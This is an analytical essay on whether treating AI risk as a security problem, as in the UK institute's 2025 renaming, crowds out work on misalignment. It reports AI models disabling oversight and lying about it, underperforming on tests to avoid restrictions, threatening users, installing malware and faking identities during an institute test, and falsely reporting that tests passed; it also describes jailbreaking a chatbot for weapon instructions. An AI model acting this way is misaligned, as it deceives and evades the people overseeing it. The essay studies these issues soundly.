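# Whether treating AI risk as a security problem crowds out concern about misalignment

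## What safety, security, misuse and misalignment mean, and what crowding out would be

In February 2025 the British government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, to the AI Security Institute. This was part of a wider shift among governments towards a security framing of AI risk, which means describing the risk using the names, categories and procedures of national security and cybersecurity.

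Critics of treating AI risk as a security problem say that it draws attention to hackers, criminals and hostile states, and away from harm that comes from a model's own tendencies. Defenders answer that it brings testing, incident reporting and lasting political support, and that a badly behaved model is a security threat anyway. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people on both sides use some words in several senses.

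### Safety and security

AI safety and AI security are usually distinguished by whether the harm is intended. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

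They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice includes a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the number again from what he received, and if the two don't match, he knows the message was damaged. A checksum doesn't stop Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her version. Bob ends up with a wrong message in either case, but to stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

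A system can do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive safely in normal conditions but let a hacker take control remotely. A medical AI may guard its records perfectly but give biased diagnoses. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as safety problems, along with software bugs and specification errors. If everyone used the terms this way, the worry about crowding out would be easy to state: a body that shifts its focus from safety to security would pay less attention to accidents and misaligned models and more to attackers.

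Not all researchers draw the line there. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) collects several rival definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) treated safety mainly as the problem of accidents in machine learning, and security as a related field. Hendrycks and colleagues placed many security problems inside safety. Thacker, from the security community, made safety a part of security. Khlaaf treated alignment, systems safety and security as three separate concepts.

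Qi and colleagues themselves sort by the direction of the harm. Safety, for them, prevents harm that a system does to the world, and security protects the system from harm by outsiders. Sorting by intent often gives the same answer, but not always. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for a thousand scam emails, without any trickery, and get them. By direction this is a safety failure, because the system's output harms people outside it. By intent it looks more like a security matter, although nobody has attacked the chatbot. The opposite case occurs when somebody tricks a model into giving bomb instructions that turn out to be too naive to use. Critics of such experiments say that no practical danger followed. Qi and colleagues point out that, from a security viewpoint, the broken guardrail is a failure whether or not it leads to harm.

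Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, count a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either malicious misuse or malfunction. They reserve "security" for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, made much the same distinction. Safety covered deliberate and accidental harms from AI, security meant protecting AI systems from attack, and the institute was to work on both.

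The institute's new name does not fit those definitions very well. In the UK Government's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers tied the name to the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all safety matters by the 2023 definitions, since AI is the tool in each and need not be the target. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, from the same month, reported that experts agreed on what AI security meant (protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoning) and found only "safety" loose. The renaming made "security" loose as well, because the word now also meant protecting the public and the state against severe dangers.

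The question of crowding out concerns safety in its narrow sense, harm that nobody intended, because that is where misalignment belongs.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, such as the harm done by the fraudster above. Lin and colleagues also apply the term to a patient who relies in good faith on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, but that patient intends no harm, so the case belongs with accidents.

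A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or disregards limits, in ways its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but no better at getting them right. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a more serious case, an early version of a leading chatbot told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack him, although no one had designed it to make such threats.

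A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whereas a capability is what the model can do. A locksmith can open your front door, but you would need different evidence to know whether he is inclined to break in. Bengio and colleagues, who use the word "propensity", report laboratory tests in which models were told to reach a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done it. The tests show that those models had the capability, but they show less about the models' disposition because few users give orders like that.

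Dispositions are also harder to measure because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good conduct in a test may not carry over. Tests of capabilities are affected too, since in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

The difference between misuse and misalignment matters for the dispute over framing because the two call for different evaluations. An evaluator studying misuse can ask mainly what the model is able to do for a person with bad intentions and whether the safeguards hold. Misalignment doesn't depend on a person's bad intentions, so the evaluator has to ask what the model will do on its own.

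Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily correct them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they report that experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are. Loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing might copy itself to new machines, but a customer service chatbot would not have that opportunity, whatever its propensities. Misalignment is one possible cause, but a person could also design or instruct a system to escape control. Work on loss of control therefore only partly overlaps with work on misalignment, which makes it difficult to count either.

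### Threat models and what security protects

A threat model is a statement of who or what might cause harm, by what route and with what means. For a house, the threat might be a burglar who uses a crowbar to get in through the back window. For an AI system, it might be a criminal group that uses cleverly worded prompts to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The definition also covers an uncompromised model, one that no attacker has hijacked, poisoned or altered, that misuses the permissions its user gave it.

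The choice of threat model changes what a developer tries to minimise. Qi and colleagues explain that safety work usually tries to minimise expected loss, the average damage over the situations a system is likely to meet. Security work is a minimax problem, in which the designer tries to minimise the greatest loss an adversary could inflict. A developer might tolerate a fault that appears once in a million requests, since it will show up only about ten times in ten million ordinary requests, but an attacker who knows the trigger can produce it every time. A misaligned model doesn't fit neatly into either approach. There is no outside adversary, but if the model behaves better in tests than in use, an average taken from the tests will understate the expected loss.

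Security specialists traditionally protect three properties. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. NIST, the US standards agency, builds its own definition of information security on the same three. They carry over to AI without much strain:

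- An attacker breaks confidentiality by extracting private training records from a chatbot.
- An attacker breaks integrity by slipping false examples into the training data, so that the finished model makes errors the attacker has chosen.
- An attacker breaks availability by flooding a model with requests until its real users cannot reach it. In a NIST presentation Vassilev lists this aim, disrupting access to the model, among the attacker's possible goals.

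A coding assistant could have secret internals, training data that nobody has tampered with and servers that never go down, and still tell its user that the software passed all its tests when the assistant had skipped them. One could perhaps stretch integrity to cover the false report. But a security team ordinarily looks for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, and there is no attacker in this case.

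### Name, mandate and methods

A security framing can change a public body's name, its mandate (the written statement of what it is for) and its methods (how its staff look for danger). Any one of these can change without the others changing.

The British institute's name is only a loose guide to its concerns. On its first anniversary, the AI Safety Institute gave its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI systems". The UK Government's current page, *AI Security Institute*, refers instead to a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". The word "security" appears in neither mission. Peter Kyle, the minister who announced the new name, promised that the institute's work "won't change", though the same announcement created a team on criminal misuse and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025)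 wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious actors, so misalignment was still a concern of the institute, at least on paper.

Mandates do the most damage when they explicitly exclude something. Qi and colleagues give an example in which a safety mandate excluded security, the reverse of what the critics fear. The US National Science Foundation set up a funding programme for *safe* learning systems and ruled out research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding that research under a different programme, so we can infer little from the exclusion about total funding for it. Omitting a topic from a mandate can matter too. American makers of medical devices already worked under a risk-management framework for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to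 issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

An organisation's methods can shift its priorities even when its mandate stays the same. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation devoted to strong defences may neglect cheap safeguards that reduce accidents but that a determined attacker could bypass. This can happen without anyone deciding that accidents are unimportant, because staff are used to judging safeguards by whether they withstand attack.

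### Crowding out

Crowding out happens when the security framing reduces the attention, money, staff or authority given to misalignment. To establish it, an investigator has to show that at least one of these fell and that the framing caused the fall. The investigator first has to choose which of the four to measure, in which organizations and over which years, and what to count as work on misalignment, and each choice can change the answer.

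Attention is one thing that could be crowded out. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on a large language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. They offer this as a sign that security thinking had been pushed to the margin, which it may well be. But a word count at a single date shows only an imbalance. It doesn't show that attention to security had fallen, or what caused the imbalance.

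The most common confusion is between the share of work that goes to misalignment and the amount. Suppose an institute has a staff of 100, of whom 30 work on misalignment. It adopts a security framing and grows to 200, of whom 40 work on misalignment. Misalignment's share of the staff has fallen from 30% to 20%, even though the number of people working on it has risen by a third. A critic who says that misalignment lost ground and a minister who says that more people work on it than ever are both telling the truth.

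Whether the number or the share of misalignment staff matters more depends on the worry. If the worry is that research will not get done, the number matters more, because 40 people will probably do more of it than 30. If the worry is about who has influence with the director, or whether the work keeps pace with a growing danger, the share is more informative, as is the fact that only 10 of the 100 new posts went to misalignment. The share can also mislead when an institute shrinks. If the original institute were cut to 50 people, with 20 on misalignment, the share would rise to 40% even though a third of the misalignment staff had gone.

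Neither figure shows the effect of the framing. Measuring that would require knowing how many people would have worked on misalignment without it, which a before-and-after comparison cannot show. If, for example, the institute would have kept 30% of its staff on misalignment under its old framing, the effect of the change depends entirely on how large the institute would have been.

| Staff without the new framing | On misalignment without it | On misalignment in fact | Effect of the framing |
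|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 fewer |
| 120 | 36 | 40 | 4 more |
| 60 | 18 | 40 | 22 more |

In all three cases, the records would show 30 people before and 40 after, so critics and defenders can agree on every published number and still disagree about crowding out. A critic might assume that the money would have come anyway (the top row), while a defender might think that ministers would have lost interest in "safety" and cut the budget (the bottom row).

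Researchers who study misuse can get round this problem with an uplift study, which Bengio and colleagues define as a comparison between how well people perform a task with an AI model and how well they perform it with a baseline, such as internet access without AI. The baseline group's results estimate how well people would do without the model. Britain had only one AI Safety Institute, which it renamed, so there is no comparable institute that kept its name to serve as a baseline. Ministers, budgets and AI models were also changing over the same period, and any of these changes could have moved staff from one subject to another.

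Weaker substitutes include comparing similar bodies that kept their names, although they differ in other ways too, and checking whether a shift had already begun before the renaming. The most direct evidence would be a written decision to turn down a misalignment project because it had no security angle. That would settle the matter only for that one project, since another funder might have picked it up.

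## The argument that security framing pushes misalignment aside

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on 14 February 2025, the day the British institute's new name became official. The essay opposes the change and starts from the everyday difference between the two words, since people speak of aviation safety but of airport security. Ministers had tied the new name to four kinds of harm, from biological weapons to child sexual abuse. All four have a "clear perpetrator", and the group thought this scope neglected systems that fail by themselves.

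The group wrote that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that people would probably hand them more and more decisions. It argued that a malfunction in a model helping to run a water supply or an electricity grid could be devastating even if nobody meant any harm. It compared worrying only about misuse to caring who the pilot is and ignoring the state of the airplane. Some of these failures would be plain unreliability, but deception and resistance to shutdown are standard examples of misalignment.

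The group told American policymakers that it would be fine to drop the word "safety" and copy the British name, as long as their own institute kept working on both misuse and the technical risks inherent in AI systems.

### The premises

The critics' case runs roughly like this:

1. Attention and money for AI risk are limited, so whatever goes to one danger is unavailable for another.
2. Security work sorts risks by who the attacker is.
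3. Misalignment has no outside attacker.
4. So security work puts misalignment last, or leaves it out altogether.

The Center for AI Policy doesn't mention budgets, but its worry depends on something like the claim about limited resources. If a government could pay for everything, it could add a team on criminal misuse without taking resources from misalignment researchers.

In the short term, it is hard to dispute that security work takes time away from work on misalignment. The British institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and an expert who is trying to trick a chatbot into giving anthrax instructions can't study misaligned models at the same time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to take on new work but warn it against overstretching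 its technical staff. The wider field is small too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) cites estimates that at most 2% of AI publications concern safety. Funders may also divide their money by category. Lin and colleagues offer their distinction between safety and security partly as a guide for funding agencies and foundations, so how the two are defined could affect which research gets funded.

The claim is weaker over several years, because budgets can grow. The Indian Express reports that the British institute has £360 million in government backing, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. The figures may not cover the same period, but the gap is large. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, so the name evidently doesn't determine the budget.

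Treating AI risk as a security problem might increase concern about misalignment, but only if officials count misalignment as a security issue. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* draws on a theory that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde published in 1998. Under this theory, when somebody persuades the public that an issue threatens its security, the issue becomes a top priority, and whoever made the claim gains the legitimacy to respond with extraordinary means. If officials don't count misalignment as a security issue, it competes with issues that have just become top priorities.

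The claim that misalignment has no outside attacker is mostly a matter of definition. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, accepts that misalignment can emerge from training with no adversary involved, but adds that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. The speaker in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* goes further and argues that misuse and misalignment will look nearly identical once people misuse AI by having it act autonomously. The critics can accept all of this because they only need the claim to hold for uncompromised models, and it does.

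The argument depends most on the claim that security work sorts risks by attacker. The UK's February 2025 announcement renaming its AI institute supports this claim. Kyle, the minister responsible, linked the new name to crimes and weapons, and promised protection from people who would use the technology "against us". Press coverage interpreted the change similarly. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a move towards fighting AI-based security challenges and crimes, and TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reported a definite shift towards cybersecurity.

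But people in security don't always sort risks this way. Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, described a risk that involves no attacker when he said, in a lecture quoted by the House of Lords Library, that AI may never "mean" us harm but that it would still be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* includes developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among security risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has launched a project that covers a catastrophic loss of control. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the institute's new name as reflecting a broader mandate that covers both safety and security.

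The claim that security framing pushes misalignment aside is not true in general. It fits cybersecurity much better than national security, where officials also plan for pandemics and floods. The UK's AI Security Institute draws on both fields.

Critics can still make a more modest claim, that security staff tend to favour dangers that have an attacker, whatever their official list contains. This may well be true, since adding loss of control to a list takes little effort and doesn't determine how staff spend their time. But critics need to explain why staff would neglect a danger they had listed. One possible explanation is the evidence that a security body asks for, and another is the remedies it knows how to use.

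### The argument from evidence

If a government tells an institute to study risks that it can already demonstrate, the institute will probably favour documented attacks over failures that people expect only from later systems. The American centre's official brief uses the phrase "demonstrable risks".

In the anthrax exercise, as The Indian Express describes it, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of the weapon and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. In another exercise, the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT. Results like these are easy to act on because anybody can see that the safeguard failed, the company can try to repair it, and the team can attack it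 again afterwards.

A researcher who suspects that models a few years from now will behave well until they get a chance to act unobserved has no such model to test. Even current models are hard to understand. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that developers shape a model through several layers of training and guardrails, and that each layer makes it harder to tell why the model does what it does. The researcher may be right and still have no evidence to show a minister for years.

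*Reflections on AISI*, by a researcher who worked at the British institute on alignment and on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), describes much the same difference. Where developers agree on the threat model and have defences, as with safeguards against biological misuse, the institute can concentrate on breaking those defences. Loss of control is "more subtle". The institute split its safety case team into several teams partly because work on present risks differs from work on risks that have yet to appear.

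Waiting for a record is particularly risky with misalignment, which CNAS warns may get worse as systems become more capable. If it does, the record of today's models will understate the danger from future ones.

Defenders of the security framing can answer that the UK AI Security Institute has itself found evidence of misalignment, which can now guide its work. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes the institute's recent test of Mythos, a model made by Anthropic. Without specific instructions to do so, the model reportedly tried to install malicious software, made up identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The institute said it was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit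 prompting.

The Center for AI Policy isn't well placed to make the argument from evidence, because it said in February 2025 that AI had already demonstrated deception. If that is right, a body devoted to demonstrated risks should have included deception from the start.

Ministers also told Parliament that month that they were "aware of the risks of tomorrow", in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), but being aware of these risks does not commit the government to spending money on them.

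A bigger difficulty is that the argument may be wrong to blame the security framing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) does describe AI security as a field that adapts the concerns of AI safety to present-day systems, which fits what the critics say. But security planners often prepare for attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Chemical and biological weapons came first in the minister's list, even though the evidence about AI's part in them then came mostly from tests of what models could do. A body with "safety" in its name and an empirical mission would also lean towards whatever it could measure. Requiring that risks be demonstrated can crowd out misalignment under either name, so the argument is a stronger objection to a mandate with that requirement than to the security framing.

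It also makes the critics' worry narrower than it was in 2025. Tests can now detect deception in current models, and an institute will presumably look for more of it. But there is still no record of failures that only a more capable model would commit or manage to hide.

### The argument from remedies

Even security staff who took misalignment seriously might address it with the tools they already have, which mostly block access to something dangerous or harden the systems around it.

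A company worried about its new coding model might limit it to fifty vetted customers, run it in a sealed-off environment and remove its permission to delete files. These measures would keep criminals from reaching the model and reduce the damage done by its mistakes. But they would not change how the model tends to behave, so if it was inclined to tell customers that their software had passed tests the model never ran, it would keep doing so.

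Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes different remedies for misuse and misalignment. The main remedy for misuse is to block malicious actors' access to dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, the paper proposes hardening the environments in which AI systems act, and understanding the reasons behind a system's actions so that people can oversee it better. Blocking and hardening are familiar work for a security team, but finding out why a model acts as it does is a different job, probably for different people.

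A forum post, *Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong*, makes a related complaint about AI companies. It argues that external oversight, evaluation and safeguards have come to dominate how people think about alignment, crowding out other ideas of what it would mean for advanced systems to behave well. It accepts that such controls are essential. Its examples come from the companies' own visions and policies, including Anthropic's. The habit can therefore develop without government encouragement, which makes it harder to attribute to the security framing.

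*Misalignment or misuse?* warns that some techniques for reducing misalignment could increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by giving people fine-grained control over an AI system's behaviour. A model that does exactly what it is told may also follow a terrorist's instructions. A body that judged research mainly by its effect on misuse would then have a reason to avoid some alignment work, which would worry critics more than simply overlooking it. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion. It holds that the techniques may still be worth using, depending on how much they change each risk, and suggests looking for methods that reduce both. Funding records could show whether any security body has turned work down for this reason.

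Defenders of the security framing reply that the tools for security and for misalignment overlap. CNAS says that many of the same detection and mitigation methods apply to compromised and misaligned models. A monitor that detects a hijacked model copying files to an outside server would probably also detect a misaligned model doing so. Google DeepMind's researchers count hardening as part of their answer to misalignment.

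Security specialists also know that models differ from ordinary software. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a practitioner explains that a single code patch may not fix a model's weakness. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its standing instructions, or accept the risk. Retraining alters the model itself, so a security team that only meant to stop a leak can also change the model's dispositions.

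Britain's AI Security Institute says it conducts and funds technical research on mitigations for loss of control as well as misuse. In January 2026 Lord Leong, answering for the government in the House of Lords, cited the institute's alignment project, which is due to distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable.

The argument from remedies is therefore a claim about the habits of security staff. They can work on a model's disposition, but they may feel little need to while the barriers hold. A well-contained model with a bad disposition may cause no trouble for years, until somebody gives it more permissions.

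### Who makes the argument

Most people who criticised the renaming raised concerns other than misalignment, and several objected that the institute would no longer work on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethical considerations. The department told UKTN, in *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), that bias had never been a priority for the institute. Birtwistle and Dudfield could be right on every point even if the institute had not cut any of its work on misalignment.

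AI Now, an American research institute, objected to the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for defence use before they were ready. She was worried about cyber vulnerabilities and about adversaries extracting sensitive training data, so in a sense she wanted more security work, done independently of industry. She is an unlikely ally for critics who fear for misalignment research, because AI Now's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* calls concerns about existential risk speculative and argues that people use them to justify a faster rollout of military AI.

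Bhatti made the opposite complaint in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*. Speaking for the Center for Data Innovation, she thought the government was already too focused on narrow AI risk and should have created an "AI Solutions Institute". More recently, Cavanaugh and Camilleri worried about the institute's access to new models after the White House asked companies to withhold them until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

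Very few critics say that misalignment itself lost out. By a strict count of the published reactions, only the Center for AI Policy does. Meyer (2025) comes close in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, observing that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the potential for "AI running amok" and asking its chair, Ian Hogarth, why. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasted the new scope with the founding aim of studying all risks, including humanity losing control of AI. Both writers were interpreting an announcement and had no evidence about what the institute's staff went on to do.

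Hogarth had already said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". If he was right, the renaming changed less than the critics feared. But the security framing would then date from 2023, so comparing the institute before and after February 2025 would miss much of the framing's effect.

In Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, came closest to making this argument. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable, he said that the renaming had muddled "two distinct concepts" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He had just spoken about the problem of keeping power over more capable machines, but he asked for a definition of safety that included financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks, which is a different complaint from saying that misalignment has been pushed aside.

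Other peers in the debate made points that support the critics' case but did not use them against the institute. Baroness Foster thought regulators could deal with intentional harm fairly easily, but that unintentional or reckless harm might be harder to detect. Baroness Harding said the institute asks what models currently do and never what they should do. She wanted ethicists and philosophers to settle the second question, as the Warnock committee did for embryo research in the 1980s.

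The politicians most worried about loss of control generally spoke well of the institute. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who had help from the campaign group PauseAI, told the Commons in December 2025 that AI might escape human control and cause human extinction. He called the institute's testing essential and complained only that it depends on the goodwill of companies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Baroness Kidron asked for the institute to have more autonomy and power. In a debate on 29 January 2026, a peer warning about advanced AI quoted the institute's report on models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

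Campaigners who want Parliament to give the institute legal powers would be expected to complain if its new name had visibly pushed misalignment aside. Their silence is some evidence that it has not, though perhaps not much, because they have little reason to criticize the institute and outsiders cannot easily see how its staff divide their time.

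## The argument that security framing brings useful discipline

Defenders of the security framing argue that security work brings habits that help against every kind of danger, such as planning for the worst case, letting outsiders test the system, and reporting its failures. This is their reply to critics who worry that security staff will neglect any danger that has no attacker behind it. Defenders add that security agencies know things nobody else does, and that a security project can keep its political support when the government changes. An older and more ambitious argument is that misalignment itself calls for the way of thinking taught in computer security.

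### Planning for the worst case

Developers usually teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by training it on a large set of examples. As Qi and colleagues explain, this reduces the risk from requests like those in the set. But someone determined to get an answer will keep rewording the question, and needs to succeed only once. Security researchers therefore tend to reject a defence as soon as one attack gets past it. They have plenty of attacks to try, since *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* counts over a hundred techniques for making models misbehave.

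Qi and colleagues conclude that organisations should manage safety and security together. An organisation that worked only on safety could train its model very well and still lose the benefit as soon as one person found a way around the training.

Qi and colleagues don't want organisations to discard every safeguard that an attacker can beat, though. Suppose a filter stops 950 of every 1,000 harmful answers that a model would otherwise give ordinary users by accident, but only 50 of every 1,000 that skilled attackers try to extract. A security team might call the filter broken, even though it prevents most accidents. Qi and colleagues would have evaluators judge it separately against accidents and against attacks.

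They make a similar point about watermarks, the hidden marks that identify text as machine-written. Watermarks help honest people know what they are reading but do much less against cheats, because for any watermarked document there is an unmarked one with the same meaning. Legislators who require watermarks to inform honest readers may wrongly expect them to stop cheats as well.

An organisation sometimes can't fully protect a model against both attacks and ordinary errors. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them, can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. For example, a self-driving car that copes better with doctored road signs might misread a few more normal ones. Someone has to decide how many ordinary errors the extra protection is worth, and a security body will probably accept more of them than a safety body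 would.

Planning for the worst case can also protect people from misaligned models. If a model has no access to a company's bank account, it can't empty the account, whether a hacker or a quirk of training makes it try. But planners have to include a model that misbehaves on its own among their worst cases. If they imagine only hackers, they may put all their effort into filtering the model's inputs and leave its access to the bank account unrestricted.

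### Testing by outsiders

Designers tend to stop looking for faults in their own work too early. *AI safety mindset*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, compares them to an amateur who invents a cipher and imagines a spy looking at the scrambled letters and giving up.

AI researchers can make the same mistake. Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Arbital points out that the AI could earn the reward much more easily by building devices that send it encrypted strings of zeros, which look like random noise, and then reveal the key. The noise would then compress to almost nothing, and the AI would earn its reward without doing any science or art. Outside scrutiny can therefore catch the kind of badly chosen goal that leads to misalignment, even when there is no attacker.

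Outsiders may find a fault and still be unable to get anyone to fix it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, discusses this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue about a company building drones to buy and sell goods. An investor suggests appointing a special adviser on robustness. A security expert answers that the company needs someone with at least the standing of a cofounder, because an adviser would have to win an argument over every precaution. She also says that nobody can add security at the end, and that for a new kind of system she expects it to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less.

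By that standard, a government institute that tests a nearly finished model is in a weak position, because it can tell the company what is wrong but can't make it go back two years and start again. *Security Mindset*, in which a software-security veteran draws lessons for alignment, is a little more hopeful. The veteran found it hard to teach most engineers to think about failure, but having one or two "champions" in a team greatly improved its chances. Unlike government testers, however, these champions were members of the team.

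### Reporting and reviewing incidents

Security teams take an interest in failures that have done no damage. Arbital repeats a story about companies that sent emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They must have assumed no one would receive the replies. Then a man registered the domain and began receiving their bounced messages, some containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

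The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that crashes the system as a security flaw. A crash may be harmless, but it proves that the code doesn't work the way they thought. The same habit would be useful with AI. If a coding model makes a harmless edit to a file it had no permission to touch, a product team might ignore it. A security team would try to find out how the model got access, and would report the event so that other developers could check their own models. With enough reports, reviewers could tell whether the problem was common or limited to one model.

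Reports might eventually matter in court as well. Qi and colleagues note that an American developer may escape liability when users break through its guardrails, partly because the industry has no settled practice for preventing this. A record of failures and repairs would help the industry settle on one.

Governments could demand this discipline from AI developers in the name of safety, without calling the work security. Arbital points out that NASA holds its software to very strict standards because a big mission has to work the first time, even though it isn't guarding against intelligent adversaries. Defenders of the security framing can fairly answer that it would bring the discipline sooner, because cybersecurity already has reporting systems and people trained to use them, while AI safety would have to build its own.

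### Classified expertise and government partners

An evaluator who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent needs to know whether the answer would work. The people who can tell may work in government laboratories and be unable to publish what they know. A security body can hire them or show them the answer in a secure room. It can also ask intelligence agencies which groups are trying to use AI to make such weapons, while an outside researcher would have to guess.

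These advantages mostly concern misuse. Governments have decades of secret research on weapons but nothing comparable on why language models deceive people. Their closest experience is with staff who abuse their access, which is relevant because some developers now plan for a model as they would for an untrusted employee.

Secrecy can also keep useful findings from people who need them. Qi and colleagues describe how the United States often found nuclear safety technology easier to share with other countries than nuclear security technology, because security information could expose weaknesses in its own systems. If a government laboratory learned how to detect a deceptive model and treated the method as security information, developers abroad might have to rediscover it. Negotiators would also have to explain what they were offering to share, since Chinese and Russian each use a single word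 for safety and security.

### Political support

A new government often wants to drop its predecessor's projects. If it can describe one as a security project, it can keep the staff and the work without seeming to endorse the politicians who started it.

The main example is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson took the survival of the institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support. He also welcomed the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities and said the administration understood that innovation and security go together.

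This is weak evidence that the security framing saved the institute. Carson wanted Congress to fund the centre, so he had a reason to describe it as popular. The centre's new name doesn't contain the word "security". MacKenzie also notes that the parent agency's work on evaluating advanced AI began under the first Trump administration, which gave Trump a separate reason to keep the institute.

The British case is awkward for defenders too, because the UK institute survived a change of government in July 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Defenders would have to show that one of these bodies would have closed or shrunk badly if ministers had kept talking about safety, and that the work on misalignment survived along with the institution and its budget. Carson himself said that lawmakers still had to give the American centre enough resources and authority.

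### The security mindset

The benefits described so far are institutional, and a government might want them even if misalignment had nothing in common with hacking. Yudkowsky, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the two problems do have something in common. MIRI published his argument in 2017 as a dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*.

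If a program takes in one kilobyte of data at a time, the number of possible inputs has about 2,400 digits. Even if a googol of those inputs (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) made the program misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might.

An attacker succeeds by searching, and Yudkowsky thinks the search matters more than the attacker. Any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined. An AI that searches hard for ways to achieve its goal is such a process, so it could find the one-in-a-trillion gap in its instructions without a hostile outsider's help.

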